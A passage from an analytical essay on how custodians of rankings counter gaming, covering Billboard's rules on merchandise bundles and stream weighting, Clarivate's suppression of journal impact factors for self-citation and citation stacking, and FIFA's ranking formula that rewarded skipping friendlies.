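These conditions ensured that the album had a price, but a fan who wanted the hoodie might pay an extra $3.49 without caring about the album. Artists kept using bundles to climb the charts. Aron A.'s *Billboard Makes Major Changes To Merch & Ticket Bundle Rules* reports that the country singer Kenny Chesney used ticket bundles to outsell Drake in 2020. That June, the single "TROLLZ", by 6ix9ine and Nicki Minaj, entered the Hot 100 at number one. According to Stereogum's *Billboard Changes Bundle Counts Towards Chart Placement*, it did so largely through merchandise bundles in the two artists' web stores, and it fell to number 34 a week later. The steep fall suggests that the promotion produced much of the first week's count,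 though songs by artists with devoted fans often drop quickly anyway.

In July 2020 Billboard admitted that its January measures had "fallen short of the intended goal of accurately reflecting consumer intent". It stopped counting albums that came with merchandise or tickets at a single price. For an album to count, the buyer now had to opt in to it as part of the purchase, as Official Charts' *Billboard announces new chart rules* explains. This was a better test of consumer intent than the January rule, which depended on whether the album added to the price.

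Billboard closed a second loophole at the same time. Some artists sold physical singles that they would ship weeks later, and included a download that counted immediately. Malt (2020), in *Billboard updates album bundle rules (again)*, calls this a "CD single chart boost ruse". Ariana Grande and Justin Bieber had sold physical copies of "Stuck with U" during its first week, and pre-ordered copies had helped Mariah Carey's "All I Want for Christmas Is You" reach number one for the first time. From then on, a physical copy counted only when the seller shipped it, and the accompanying download didn't count.

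Three years later Billboard partly reversed itself. From 30 June 2023 it accepted up to two "fan packs" per album, each pairing a physical album with a physical item such as a T-shirt. It still did not count downloads bundled with merchandise. Complete Music Update's *Billboard updates chart rules on bundles yet again* (2023) gives a practical reason to distrust these downloads, which is that buyers had redeemed only a small number of those in earlier bundles. Physical copies also cost money to make and post, so inflating a count with them is more expensive.

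The case for bringing bundles back was weak, though. Billboard relied on research by Luminate, its data supplier and sister company, in which 48% of Generation Z music fans wanted their favourite artists to offer more merchandise. This is evidence that fans want merchandise, but not that people who buy a T-shirt with an album want the album, which was the point in dispute.

By 2025 attention had moved to downloads sold directly from artists' own stores. Whiskey Riff (2025) names two suspected or actual tricks. Labels or managers were thought to be using bots to buy albums, and some artists, Taylor Swift among them, released version after version of an album in the days after it came out, with every sale counting towards the same title. American Songwriter sets out the rules that became public in March 2025:

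- Buyers must redeem a digital album from an artist's or label's store before it counts, and must pass a captcha, a test meant to keep out automated buyers.
- An album can have only four digital versions exclusive to the artist's store in its lifetime, including deluxe editions, and none can go on sale in the middle of the first week.
- These exclusive digital albums must cost at least $7.99. The minimum is also $7.99 for CDs and cassettes, and $15.99 for vinyl.
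- If a store's physical shipments depart from established sales trends, it must supply tracking details, the buyers' locations and whether they used a VPN, a service that hides where an internet user is.
- A store that submits illegitimate data three times in 12 months may lose the right to report sales for at least 90 days.

The minimum price would do little by itself to stop a label from buying its own records. Ten thousand downloads at $7.99 cost about $80,000, but a buyer that also owns the store gets most of that money back. The other checks matter more because they make it harder to pass off one buyer as ten thousand. The suspension rule also gives stores a reason to police their own sales, since a suspension would also hurt honest artists who sell there.

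Billboard has been more cautious with newer formats. "Smart Media Albums" became eligible in October 2026, but only from manufacturers that Billboard has approved. ZATAP, one of those manufacturers, tells its customers that some of the rules are meant to control gaming while the format is introduced. Bundles, by contrast, had been on sale for years before Billboard wrote general conditions for them.

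Each of these announcements gives the date of a rule and Billboard's stated reason for it, but the amount of gaming is much harder to work out. Press reports favour famous artists who nearly reached number one, and a modest purchase that lifted an unknown album from 90th place to 60th would attract little attention. If complaints about bundles died down after July 2020, the rule may have worked, or labels may have switched to something less visible. The bots that worried people in 2025 fit the second explanation, but nobody outside Billboard and its data suppliers can say how many downloads the bots bought.

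### What a stream is worth

Billboard first counted streams towards its album chart in late 2014. It treated 1,500 streams of an album's songs as one sale, which brought in roughly the same revenue. It also counted ten song downloads as one album. The streams could all be of the same song, so a single hit played 1,500 times counted as much as a customer buying the whole album.

In 2018 Billboard started giving subscribers' paid streams more weight than free, ad-supported ones. It has adjusted the weights since, and another change takes effect in January 2027. Two hypothetical albums in the same week illustrate the effect of the weights. Album A sells 10,000 copies and has 30 million paid streams and 6 million free ones. Album B sells 5,000 copies and has 21 million paid streams and 30 million free ones.

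| Rates introduced in | Paid streams per album unit | Free streams per album unit | Album A's units | Album B's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 34,000 | 39,000 |
| 2018 | 1,250 | 3,750 | 35,600 | 29,800 |
| January 2026 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 42,400 | 38,000 |
| January 2027 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 44,000 | 46,000 |

Under the January 2026 rates, album B gets 5,000 units for its sales, 21,000 for paid streams and 12,000 for free streams. The next change raises the free-stream figure to 20,000 and puts B ahead. B also led in 2014 but lost the lead in 2018, although the public buys and streams the same amount in every row.

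Before the 2014 change, Billboard's director of charts, Silvio Pietroluongo, told WNYC how albums had moved in a trial on one week's data. Bette Midler's new album, which had no hit single for people to stream, fell from third place to sixth. Hozier's, which contained "Take Me to Church", rose from 17th to 10th.

No single rate for weighting streams is correct. If Billboard weights them by the money they bring in, the chart ranks albums roughly by revenue, whereas counting every play equally comes closer to ranking them by listening. Both are reasonable aims for a chart, and each favours different artists.

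YouTube, where much of the listening is free, wanted Billboard to count every play equally. Billboard had included YouTube data in the Hot 100 since 2013 and in the album chart since the start of 2020. In December 2025 YouTube called Billboard's formula outdated and announced that it would stop supplying data after 16 January 2026. It pointed out that streaming makes up 84% of American recorded-music revenue. But that figure combines paid and free streaming, so it doesn't help in deciding how to weight one against the other.

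Billboard was already making free streams count for more. Music Business Worldwide's *On-demand streams to count more under Billboard's new method* reports that, starting with the chart dated 17 January, an album would need a third fewer free streams to earn a unit. Paid streams also gained weight, so a paid stream would still count 2.5 times as much as a free one, down from 3 times. Billboard defended its approach in a reply quoted by MusicRadar, saying it balanced consumer access, revenue analysis, data validation and industry guidance, but YouTube still left. If 20 million of album B's free streams had been on YouTube, B would have dropped from 38,000 units to 30,000 with no change in its audience.

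On 9 November 2026 the two sides announced a settlement. Free streams will count at 1.5 to 1, and YouTube's data will return with the charts dated 16 January 2027. Houghton's *Free Streams Count More on Billboard Charts, YouTube Returns* (2026) reports that Billboard attributes the new rate to an annual review of digital revenue, while Stereogum's *YouTube Streams Will Once Again Count Toward Billboard Charts* (2026) says that Billboard relented. The timing supports Stereogum's account, though both accounts could be true. YouTube supplies part of the count and has an interest in how heavily that part is weighted, even though it doesn't compete for a place on the chart. A custodian has to bargain with such a supplier if it can't get the data elsewhere.

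The year without YouTube was hard on artists with large audiences there. Drake released three albums in May 2026, and they took the top three places on the Billboard 200, but the millions of views of his videos on YouTube did not count. He complained about the latest change on Instagram in November. Milam (2026), in *Drake Declares Music Industry Is 'Cooked' Following Major Billboard Change*, interprets his complaint as an objection to both the greater weight for free streams and the repeated rule changes. The chart also has a version break at each end of the year. About 1.5 million free streams are worth 600 album units in 2026 and will be worth 1,000 in 2027, so an album could have a higher total next year with a smaller audience.

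### Streams that nobody hears

Giving free streams more weight also means that cheating with them takes fewer streams and accounts. One account playing a three-minute song nonstop can play it 3,360 times in a week. To add 10,000 album units in a week, a cheat needs 25 million free streams under the 2026 rates, or about 7,400 such accounts, and 15 million under the 2027 rates, or about 4,500 accounts. An account that plays one song day and night is easy to spot, so a careful cheat would need many more accounts, each playing less.

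The chart's compiler has trouble detecting fake plays. In 2014 the company that then supplied Billboard's data told WNYC that it received streams only as running totals, and couldn't tell whether somebody who played an album's first track went on to the second. Such totals also wouldn't show that a group of accounts was playing the same song all night. The streaming service can see this because it has a record for each account, so the compiler depends on the service to remove fake plays before reporting a total. American Songwriter presents the March 2025 rules as partly a response to streaming bots, but the provisions it quotes deal with purchases from stores.

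In 2024 American prosecutors charged a musician, Michael Smith, with stealing royalties by using automated accounts to play a huge catalogue of AI-generated songs billions of times. He allegedly spread the plays over so many songs that none showed a suspicious peak. Chart fraud should be easier to detect than royalty fraud of the same size, because the plays all have to go to one song or album. Real fans who leave a song on repeat to help a favourite artist are a harder case, since their accounts can look much like a bot's.

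### Old hits and AI-generated songs

Some rules change for reasons other than gaming. In October 2025 Billboard tightened its rules for removing old songs from the Hot 100, because successful songs were staying on it for a year or two. MPR News' *After months of the same songs on the Hot 100* blames streaming services, whose algorithms keep feeding people songs they have already played, and radio stations that are slow to drop a hit. The table shows how low a song can rank before Billboard removes it.

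| Weeks on the chart | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Below 50 | Below 50 |
| 26 | No separate limit | Below 25 |
| 52 | Below 25 | Below 10 |
| 78 | No separate limit | Below 5 |

The new rule removed ten songs in its first week, including Teddy Swims' "Lose Control", which had been on the chart for a record 112 weeks and had recently stood at number 6. Nobody accused Swims of cheating, and people were still playing the song enough to keep it on the chart by a plain count of popularity. Billboard had decided that the Hot 100 should rank current hits, and the old measure no longer did that well.

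The change has drawbacks. "Lose Control" may now keep its record for a decade, because later songs face a stricter rule. Billboard can also make exceptions. It kept Billie Eilish's "Wildflower" on the chart in its 70th week because the song was climbing, from number 63 to number 50. That seems sensible, but an exception made by judgement is easier to dispute than a fixed threshold. The Official Charts Company, which runs the British charts, chose a gentler method in 2017. It began to halve the value of streams for older songs in steady decline, so an old song could stay on the chart if enough people still played it.

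Australia's chart body, ARIA, excludes wholly AI-generated tracks from its charts, starting with the one dated 31 August 2026 (ARIA, 2026). The rule follows principles from the international record-industry federation IFPI, and recordings that use generative AI in a supporting role can still enter. An excluded track's plays may be genuine, so checking for bots won't help ARIA enforce the rule. ARIA needs to know how the recording was made, which play counts don't show.

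## Case histories: citation indexes

A citation index records which scholarly articles cite which others. One of the best known is the Web of Science, run by Clarivate, a listed company that sells research data. Clarivate uses it to calculate journals' impact factors, which it publishes each June. Many universities treat the impact factor as a sign of quality when they judge researchers' work, so authors want to publish in journals with high impact factors, and publishers can charge them higher fees.

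Billboard often has to trust the totals a streaming service sends, but Clarivate has a record of every citation it counts. Most of the gaming Clarivate deals with consists of real citations, though, so the record alone isn't enough to detect it.

### The impact factor

Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) defines the impact factor for 2025 as

(citations in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 or 2024) / (number of articles and reviews it published in 2023 and 2024)

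The impact factor counts citations to editorials and letters in its numerator but leaves the editorials and letters themselves out of its denominator, so any that attract citations raise a journal's score. Clarivate uses features such as length, abstracts and references to decide which items count as articles, which makes it harder for a journal to shrink the denominator by relabelling its papers.

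The guide illustrates the ranking with ten imaginary journals in one subject category. Their impact factors are 1.8, 1.6, 1.5, 1.5, 1.3, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Suppose the eighth, Title H, published 100 articles in 2023 and 2024 combined, and other journals cited them 90 times in 2025. Title H publishes 50 articles in 2025, and its editor persuades each article's authors to add one reference to a recent article in Title H.

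| | Without the extra references | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Citations from other journals | 90 | 90 |
| Citations from Title H itself | 0 | 50 |
| Impact factor | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Place in the category | 8th | 5th |
| Quarter of the category | Bottom | Second |

One extra reference per paper can move a journal past three rivals, and no reader would find the reference odd. The impact factor's two-year window makes this easy, because the editor only has to steer authors towards the journal's recent papers.

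Since 2024 Clarivate has given impact factors to one decimal place instead of three, so many more journals tie. Kaggle's leaderboard lacked this kind of coarse rounding. Rounding stops journals from competing over thousandths of a point, but a journal at 1.44 can now pass all the others tied at 1.4 with a few more citations.

### Detecting self-citation and citation stacking

Clarivate looks for journals whose citation patterns fall outside the normal range for their category. For self-citation, it calculates the share of citations in the impact factor's numerator that come from the journal itself. It then ranks all the journals in the category with and without self-citations, and calls the change in the journal's position the distortion of its rank. Since 2020 it has also checked how many of the journal's references cite the journal itself.

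If the pattern is abnormal enough, Clarivate suppresses the journal's impact factor for a year. The Web of Science still covers the journal's articles. Clarivate warns the publisher before the annual release, and the publisher can appeal, but only with data.

Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) gives figures for each journal. Here are some of them:

| Journal | Category | Self-citations in the numerator | Distortion of rank |
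|---|---|---|---|
| Media Education | Communication | 92% | 35% |
| Russian Journal of Physical Chemistry B | Atomic, molecular and chemical physics | 79% | 40% |
| Jordan Journal of Mechanical and Industrial Engineering | Mechanical engineering | 64% | 43% |
| Mechanics of Advanced Materials and Structures | Multidisciplinary materials science | 52% | 29% |
| Mechanics of Advanced Materials and Structures | Materials characterization and testing | 52% | 13% |
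| Lobachevskii Journal of Mathematics | Mathematics | 49% | 35% |

Without its self-citations, Media Education's impact factor would drop by 92%. Another journal's would drop by 52%, and its self-citations distort its rank by 29% in one category but 13% in another, because the impact factors of competing journals are closer together in the first.

In the imaginary category, Title H's self-citation share is 50 out of 140, or 36%, and its self-citations move it three places out of ten. If distortion is the number of places moved divided by the number of journals in the category, Title H's is 30%, about the same as for several suppressed journals. But every journal on the 2025 list had a self-citation share of at least 49%, so Title H might well avoid suppression. With 86 self-citations, it would tie for first place and its share would still be just under 49%. Its distortion would then be 70%,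 higher than that of any journal on the list, so it helps that Clarivate looks at both figures.

The guide gives no numerical threshold for either. In 2018 The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog on academic publishing, inferred from earlier suppressions that Clarivate's thresholds were far too lenient. By its account, a journal could raise its impact factor nearly fivefold, take first place in its category and still avoid suppression.

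Journals can get around a check on self-citation by citing one another. Clarivate calls this citation stacking, and names the citing journal the donor and the cited journal the recipient. It looks at how much of the recipient's numerator comes from the donor, and at how many of the donor's citations to the recipient fall within the two years that count. Researchers normally cite older papers too, so a heavy concentration in those two years is suspicious. (Clarivate exempts new journals, which have no older papers to cite.)

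Clarivate suppressed two such pairs of journals in 2025. In the first, Applied Organometallic Chemistry supplied 17% of the citations in the numerator of Chemical Methodologies' impact factor, and 87% of its citations to that journal fell in the two-year window. In the second, Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution supplied 31% of the numerator for the Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology, with 83% of its citations to that journal in the window. Clarivate suppressed the donors as well as the recipients, although citing another journal does not raise a donor's own impact factor.

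Both publishers in the first pair objected. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that tracks withdrawn scientific papers, reports that the head of Chemical Methodologies' publisher attributed the citations to a genuine overlap in research and denied any ties to the other journal. Wiley, which publishes Applied Organometallic Chemistry, said an internal investigation had found no integrity problems. In a comment below the article, Alexander Magazinov says he had warned the journal a year earlier that six of its papers contained at least 809 citations to one individual's work. Such citations would benefit a researcher, and any journal that gained from them could have had no part in arranging them. Clarivate's table adds up citations by journal, so readers can't use it to tell this apart from a deal between editors.

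### A survey article in a small field

The 2018 suppressions included a case that was probably innocent. The journal History of Economic Ideas had published a survey of the previous two years' research in its field. The survey naturally cited a large share of the recent papers in the field's other journals. Those citations made up 64% of the impact factor numerator for the Journal of the History of Economic Thought and 56% for its European counterpart. Clarivate suppressed all three journals for stacking.

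Historians of economics protested in the comments on the Scholarly Kitchen's post. One wrote that only one or two hundred scholars attend the field's annual conferences, so a single survey can easily account for most of a journal's citations. The editor of History of Economic Ideas said the other two journals bore no responsibility, and offered to title future surveys so that Clarivate's software could recognize and exclude them. Another commenter complained that Clarivate had given no warning. A defender of Archives of Budo, which was suppressed for self-citation the same year, argued that it was the only martial-arts journal with an impact factor and so had few others to exchange citations with.

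Quaderi (2020), writing as editor-in-chief of Clarivate's Web of Science, argues in *The positive case for suppression* that a distorted figure misrepresents a journal's place in the literature whatever caused it. She says suppression isn't meant as a punishment, and compares it to retraction, which often follows an honest mistake. She has a point about the history journals, because an impact factor that owes 64% of its value to one article is a poor guide to a journal's influence, even if everyone involved behaved well.

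But if accuracy were the only aim, Clarivate could remove the survey's citations and publish the corrected figure, as another commenter on the 2018 post suggested. Suppression discards the honest citations along with the suspect ones. A good reason to do this is deterrence, since a journal that lost only its undeserved citations would risk nothing by gaming. This makes suppression a punishment in practice, and journals experience it as one. In Retraction Watch's *Truly devastating* (2023), the president of the Serbian Genetics Society uses those words to describe the suppression of its journal, Genetika, and disputes that the journal took part in stacking.

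In 2020 Clarivate improved the procedure by comparing each journal with others in its category instead of with the whole index, to allow for fields where self-citation is common. Two publishers won appeals that year by showing good scholarly reasons for their journals' self-citation. However, comparison within a category doesn't help much when the category is broad, such as sport sciences, in which Clarivate includes martial arts.

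According to the Scholarly Kitchen, journals that return after a suppression cite themselves far less than before. This is encouraging, but part of the drop would probably happen anyway, because Clarivate suppresses journals in years when their figures are extreme, and extreme figures tend to fall back.

### Twenty suppressions in 2018 and twenty in 2025

The yearly totals don't show a clear trend:

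| Release of the *Journal Citation Reports* | Journals suppressed |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 20 |
| 2020 | 33 |
| 2021 | 10 |
| 2022 | 3 |
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 17 |
| 2025 | 20 |

All 33 suppressions in 2020 were for self-citation, but Clarivate changed its method for detecting self-citation that year, so the rise doesn't show that journals had started to cite themselves more. Retraction Watch's *‘Biased’ and ‘unethical’* mentions that several of these journals, including Body Image, fought the decision. The fall to three by 2022 could mean that editors had become more careful under the new method or had learned to stay within its limits.

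A Clarivate spokesperson told Retraction Watch (2024) that the increase in 2024 came partly from adding 7,200 journals from two other indexes, one for the arts and humanities and one for emerging journals. With more journals to check, Clarivate will find more above its thresholds even if the rate of gaming stays the same.

The suppression rate is a better measure than the count. In 2018 Clarivate suppressed 20 of about 12,300 journals, or 0.16%. Clarivate (2025) puts coverage in 2025 at 22,249 journals, so the same number of suppressions was 0.09%. Even the rate is hard to compare across years, because the newly added journals differ from the older ones and the method has changed. Clarivate's *Advancing transparency and responsible journal evaluation* (2026), which announces the 2026 release, reports coverage of 22,643 journals but not the number of suppressions.

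A low rate also doesn't mean that gaming is rare, because a journal like Title H, with a self-citation share of 36%, would not be counted if Clarivate let it through.

### Editors who ask for citations

Surveys of authors can detect pressure to add citations that is too mild to show in a journal's citation totals. For a 2012 article in *Science*, Allen Wilhite and Eric Fong asked researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business about coerced citation. They counted a request as coercive only if the editor asked for more citations to the editor's own journal without naming any relevant work or saying that the manuscript had neglected any. Of the 6,672 people who replied, about one in five said this had happened to them.

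In 2017 Fong and Wilhite published survey results from 18 disciplines, based on more than 12,000 replies from over 110,000 scholars. Most respondents disapproved of padding reference lists, but many felt pressured to do it. The response rate was low, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The surveys also count authors, not journals, and one persistent editor can press hundreds of authors. They are therefore good evidence that many authors encounter coerced citation, but weaker evidence of how many journals practise it.

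The International Journal of Surgery is an example of how much a journal can gain from a citation requirement. The plastic surgeon Riaz Agha founded it in 2003 and sold it with its sister journals to the publisher Wolters Kluwer in 2022. Retraction Watch's *Controversial editorial practices boost plastic surgeon’s publishing empire* (2026) examines the journals' instructions, which required authors to follow and cite the relevant reporting guideline, a checklist of what a study should describe. Agha and colleagues had written several of these guidelines and published them in the International Journal of Surgery.

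Authors complied, and 1,509 of the 1,568 papers in the International Journal of Surgery Case Reports in 2024 cited Agha's work. He and his colleagues also updated the guidelines every two years, so one version was always within the impact factor's two-year window.

The journal's impact factor was 15.3, compared with 16.9 for the top surgery journal. Three of the guideline papers, which received 1,185 citations in 2022, contributed 3.4 of the 15.3 points. Without them the journal's impact factor would have been 11.9, and without two popular reviews on COVID-19 as well, it would have been 6.9. Authors cited the COVID-19 reviews without being required to, but the reviews still show how heavily an average can depend on a few papers.

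A reader suggested using the median number of citations per article instead, so that a few heavily cited guidelines would barely affect the result. But most articles collect only a few citations in so short a time, so thousands of journals would tie. Mario Malički of Stanford University, who supports asking authors to cite guidelines, pointed out that a ranking could easily exclude those citations. That would be simpler, though Clarivate would have to decide which papers count as guidelines.

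Clarivate's published checks may be poorly suited to this case. The three papers accounted for 22% of the numerator, well below the self-citation shares of the suppressed journals. Many of the citations came from several sister journals, so a test for stacking that compares journals two at a time would split them among several pairs. The instructions to authors included the requirement, but a purely statistical check wouldn't cover them.

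Retraction Watch published its findings on 12 March 2026. A week later Clarivate put six of the group's journals on hold, meaning it stopped adding their new articles to the Web of Science while it reviewed the journals. Retraction Watch reports that Clarivate declined to say why. The timing strongly suggests that the article prompted the hold, although the site had raised other concerns about the group before, including apparently irregular study registrations. Agha did not respond to Retraction Watch's requests for comment.

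By April, according to Retraction Watch (2026), Wolters Kluwer had dropped some of the citation requirements. Agha had by then started another publishing company and moved his newer guidelines to a journal there. One of these guidelines had already collected more than 1,000 citations, nearly all from the Wolters Kluwer group, so the requirement had been sending citations to the new company's journal. As with the school tests in Texarkana, an outsider exposed the problem, in this case nearly four years after the impact factor's peak year.

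### Removing journals from the index

A hold can lead to delisting, which removes a journal from the Web of Science and takes away its impact factor. A delisted journal usually can't apply to return for two years, while a suppressed journal can get its impact factor back after one.

Clarivate also delists journals for problems that citation counts don't reveal, such as fake peer review. Its editors assess journals against 24 quality criteria, and since 2023 they have used AI tools to help choose which journals to re-examine. In March 2023 Clarivate delisted about 82 journals in one update, more than it suppressed from 2022 through 2025 combined. Times Higher Education's *Nineteen Hindawi journals delisted by Clarivate’s Web of Science* (2023) reports that 19 of the delisted journals were from the publisher Hindawi.

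Clarivate's *Why journals are put on hold in Web of Science Core Collection* calls a hold neutral, but says that about 85% of held journals end up delisted. Clarivate places a hold only after a first review finds valid concerns, so the high rate could mean that it holds the right journals, or that journals rarely change the editors' minds. The same editors decide on holds and delistings, so the rate alone can't show which explanation is right.

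Since 2024, Clarivate has offered to keep a journal in its index, or to shorten its exclusion, if the publisher investigates and corrects the record. Clarivate placed the large journal Heliyon on hold from September 2024 to May 2026. Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions* describes an audit that led to more than 1,000 retractions, corrections and expressions of concern. Clarivate then agreed to index everything Heliyon had published during the hold and to give the journal an impact factor again.

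Other journals cleaned up only after Clarivate had delisted them. Science of the Total Environment, delisted in November 2025, retracted 165 papers in 2026, mostly over suspicious authorship changes or editors' conflicts of interest, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* (2026). Clarivate delisted Bioengineered in May 2025. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports that its publisher stopped taking submissions two months later and was still retracting papers in October 2026. The threat of delisting may explain some of this work, but it can't fully explain retractions at a journal already delisted, unless perhaps the journal is trying to get back in.

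### Retracted papers and highly cited researchers

Starting with the 2025 release, Clarivate no longer counts citations to or from retracted papers. Only 0.04% of papers in the Web of Science have been retracted, but the recent rate is about 0.2%, and Quaderi said the company wanted to act before such citations could distort impact factors widely. The new rule affected 1% of journals in its first year.

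Retracted papers still count in the impact factor's denominator. In Clarivate's example, a journal with ten articles and ten citations loses two citations, and its impact factor falls from 1.0 to 0.8. A large journal with 4,810 citations to 1,015 articles loses four, and its impact factor stays at 4.7. The formula now slightly penalizes retractions and gives small journals a reason to avoid retracting well-cited papers, although Clarivate says that when it reviews journals on hold, it doesn't penalize retractions and often expects them.

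Clarivate also publishes a yearly list of highly cited researchers, from which it excludes far more contestants. It left out about 500 people over integrity concerns in 2022, 1,000 in 2023, more than 2,000 in 2024 and 2,400 in 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers*. In 2025 it excluded 432 of them for publishing at an implausible rate. Times Higher Education's *‘Hyperprolific authors’ omitted from highly cited researcher list* adds that most of these were in China.

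These numbers are far larger than the 20 suppressed journals, but the list contains only about 7,000 awards and selects people for extreme citation counts. Researchers with inflated citations are therefore much more likely to be among the candidates than in a random sample. The growth in exclusions is again poor evidence that gaming grew, because Clarivate added checks and applied them more consistently over the same years.

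The latest list, in Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers 2026* (2026), gives 7,090 awards to 6,802 people but doesn't include the total number of exclusions. The warning signs it describes include extreme self-citation and getting more than half of one's citations from co-authors. Clarivate also discards highly cited papers by people it excluded in earlier years, so that those papers don't crowd out other candidates.

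In 2026 Clarivate began setting a separate limit on the number of papers for each field. This let in more researchers in clinical medicine, where people typically publish more than in fields such as geosciences. Clarivate had made a similar change to its self-citation test for journals in 2020.

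## Case histories: sports rankings

The world governing bodies of football, chess and cycling publish their ranking formulas, unlike Clarivate, which keeps its suppression thresholds private. Anyone can therefore work out beforehand what a match or race is worth. Teams and players can also choose some of their opponents and events, so much of the gaming in these sports is clever scheduling that breaks no rule.

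### Football matches that were not worth winning

FIFA ranks about 210 national teams and uses the ranking to decide which teams play each other. For the 2018 World Cup, it put the host, Russia, and the seven highest-ranked qualifiers in Pot 1, then drew one team from each of four pots into every group. Teams in Pot 1, which included Germany and Brazil, therefore could not meet each other in the group stage.

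From 2006 to 2018, a team's points for a match were

*P* = *M* × *I* × *T* × *C*

- *M* is the result: 3 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss, with 2 and 1 after a penalty shoot-out.
- *I* is the importance of the match: 1 for a friendly, 2.5 for a qualifier, 3 for a continental tournament and 4 for the World Cup.
- *T* is the strength of the opponent: 200 minus its rank, with 200 for the top team and a minimum of 50.
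- *C* is the average strength of the two teams' continental confederations. After the 2014 World Cup, South America had 1, Europe 0.99 and everyone else 0.85.

FIFA averaged these points over the matches of the past 12 months. It then added 50%, 30% and 20% of the averages for the three years before that. If a team played fewer than five matches in a year, FIFA counted the missing ones as defeats.

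The trouble came from the averaging. Cea, Durán and colleagues (2019), in *An analytics approach to the FIFA ranking procedure*, give the example of Chile, which in August 2014 had averaged 673.61 points over the preceding year. Beating the best team in the world in a friendly would have earned it 3 × 1 × 200 × 1 = 600 points. Suppose Chile had played ten matches that year. Its eleventh would have changed the average as follows:

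| Eleventh match | Points | New average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, win against the top team | 600 | 666.9 | −6.7 |
| Friendly, win against a South American team ranked 50th | 450 | 653.3 | −20.3 |
| Friendly, draw with the top team | 200 | 630.6 | −43.1 |
| Qualifier, win against a South American team ranked 50th | 1,125 | 714.6 | +41.0 |

A strong team did best in the FIFA rankings by playing its qualifiers and skipping friendlies. In October 2013, when FIFA set the seeds for the 2014 World Cup, Switzerland took the last seeded place with 1,138 points, two more than the Netherlands and Italy. Switzerland had played three friendlies in the previous year, the Netherlands five and Italy six. Cea and colleagues calculate that Chile, which was 12th, would have been second if it had played no friendlies.

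Some federations worked this out. The Day's *Romania, Wales set to be surprise World Cup top seeds* reports that Romania took advice from a consultant on the formula and played one friendly in the year before the July 2015 draw for World Cup qualifying. Wales played none. UEFA, the European confederation, listed both in Pot 1, with Italy and France in Pot 2.

Poland used the same method for the World Cup itself. It won eight of its ten qualifiers, and IBTimes UK notes that after a draw with Slovenia in November 2016 it played no friendly for a year. Its next two came in November 2017, just after FIFA had fixed the pots. FIFA based the pots on the October 2017 ranking, in which Poland was sixth with 1,323 points and Spain was eighth with 1,218, which left Spain in Pot 2. A few friendlies could have closed that 105-point gap. If a team averages 900 points over eight matches and then wins three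 friendlies worth 450 points each, its average falls by 123.

Poland earned part of its rise by winning eight of its ten qualifiers. But the best of the ten statistical models compared in *Ranking soccer teams on basis of their current strength* puts Poland only 14th in October 2017. The paper also cites Poland's last place in its World Cup group as evidence that the seeding was wrong. That is weaker evidence, because three matches prove little and Germany, the top-ranked team, also went out in the group stage.

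Researchers have also used the formula to plan whole schedules. *How to improve a team's position in the FIFA ranking?* (Lasek, Szlavik and colleagues, 2016) treats the choice of future matches as an optimization problem. According to Abernethy's *Dynamic Network 3* (2018), Lasek and colleagues argue that Ukraine could have reached a higher pot for the 2016 European championship by following their method. Bootsma's *Leverage position on the FIFA Ranking* (2015) presents a similar tool, which predicts results with Elo ratings and then selects opponents for friendlies. Bootsma tested it on scenarios for England. These simulations show that the formula could be gamed, but not how many federations gamed it.

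The formula's yearly discounting of older results was a larger fault than its inclusion of friendlies. Cea and colleagues built a reference ranking for the 2014 World Cup teams by simulating a round-robin tournament 100 million times, then measured the official ranking's squared error against it, giving the top places more weight. Leaving out friendlies cut the error from 35.6 to 31.3, while ending the discounting cut it to 27.2. Both figures come from a single month's ranking, though, and the reference is itself a model.

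FIFA took about five years to deal with the loophole after it became widely known. We Global Football, an independent ranking site, says in *A Scathing Review of FIFA's new ELO Rankings* that it was promoting smart scheduling of friendlies in 2013. Inside World Football's *FIFA to review ranking after report says WC seedings are being gamed* followed an article in *The Times* on how friendlies were hurting England. Dawn's *FIFA rankings ‘loophole’ likely to disappear after World Cup draw* (2017) reports that in November 2017 FIFA would not say whether its review would deal with the problem. FIFA used the old formula for the World Cup draw two weeks later. It had a reasonable case for waiting, since some federations had planned their fixtures around the published rules. The FIFA Council approved a new formula in June 2018, which FourFourTwo's *FIFA overhauls world ranking system* describes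 as an attempt to combat "manipulation".

### FIFA's Elo-based formula

The new formula is a version of Elo in which the importance of the match, *I*, replaces the constant *K*. FIFA divides the difference between the teams' points by 600 where chess uses 400. In FIFA's own example, a team with 1,300 points beats one with 1,500 in a continental qualifier. Its expected result was 0.32, so it gains 25 × 0.68 = 17 points and its opponent loses 17. The importance *I* now takes these values:

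| Match | *I* |
|---|---|
| Friendly outside the official calendar windows | 5 |
| Friendly inside them | 10 |
| Nations League, group phase | 15 |
| Qualifier, or Nations League play-off or final | 25 |
| Continental finals, before and from the quarter-finals | 35 and 40 |
| World Cup finals, before and from the quarter-finals | 50 and 60 |

A team can no longer lose points by winning. FIFA also dropped the confederation factor, under which, as Abernethy points out, Australia would have received 92.5% of what Chile got for the same friendly win over Brazil. However, a team's points stay the same while it isn't playing, so an overrated team still benefits from avoiding matches. It's also hard to tell how much the formula helped end the avoidance of friendlies, because new Nations League competitions took most of the dates for friendlies in Europe and in North and Central America at about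 the same time.

To smooth the transition, FIFA kept the teams in their old order and set their starting scores four points apart, so any places gained by avoiding friendlies carried over. Poland, then eighth, would have started with about 1,572 points. It fell to 18th in the first table under the new formula, but FIFA's *France on top as new ranking formula introduced* (2018) attributes the fall to a disappointing World Cup.

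In one large exception to the formula, a team that would lose points in the knockout rounds of a final tournament loses none. If two equally rated teams meet in a World Cup quarter-final, the winner gains 30 points and the loser keeps all of its points, so 30 new points enter the system. The exception still applied at the 2026 World Cup, where Morocco World News explained that Morocco could gain points in its quarter-final but could not lose any.

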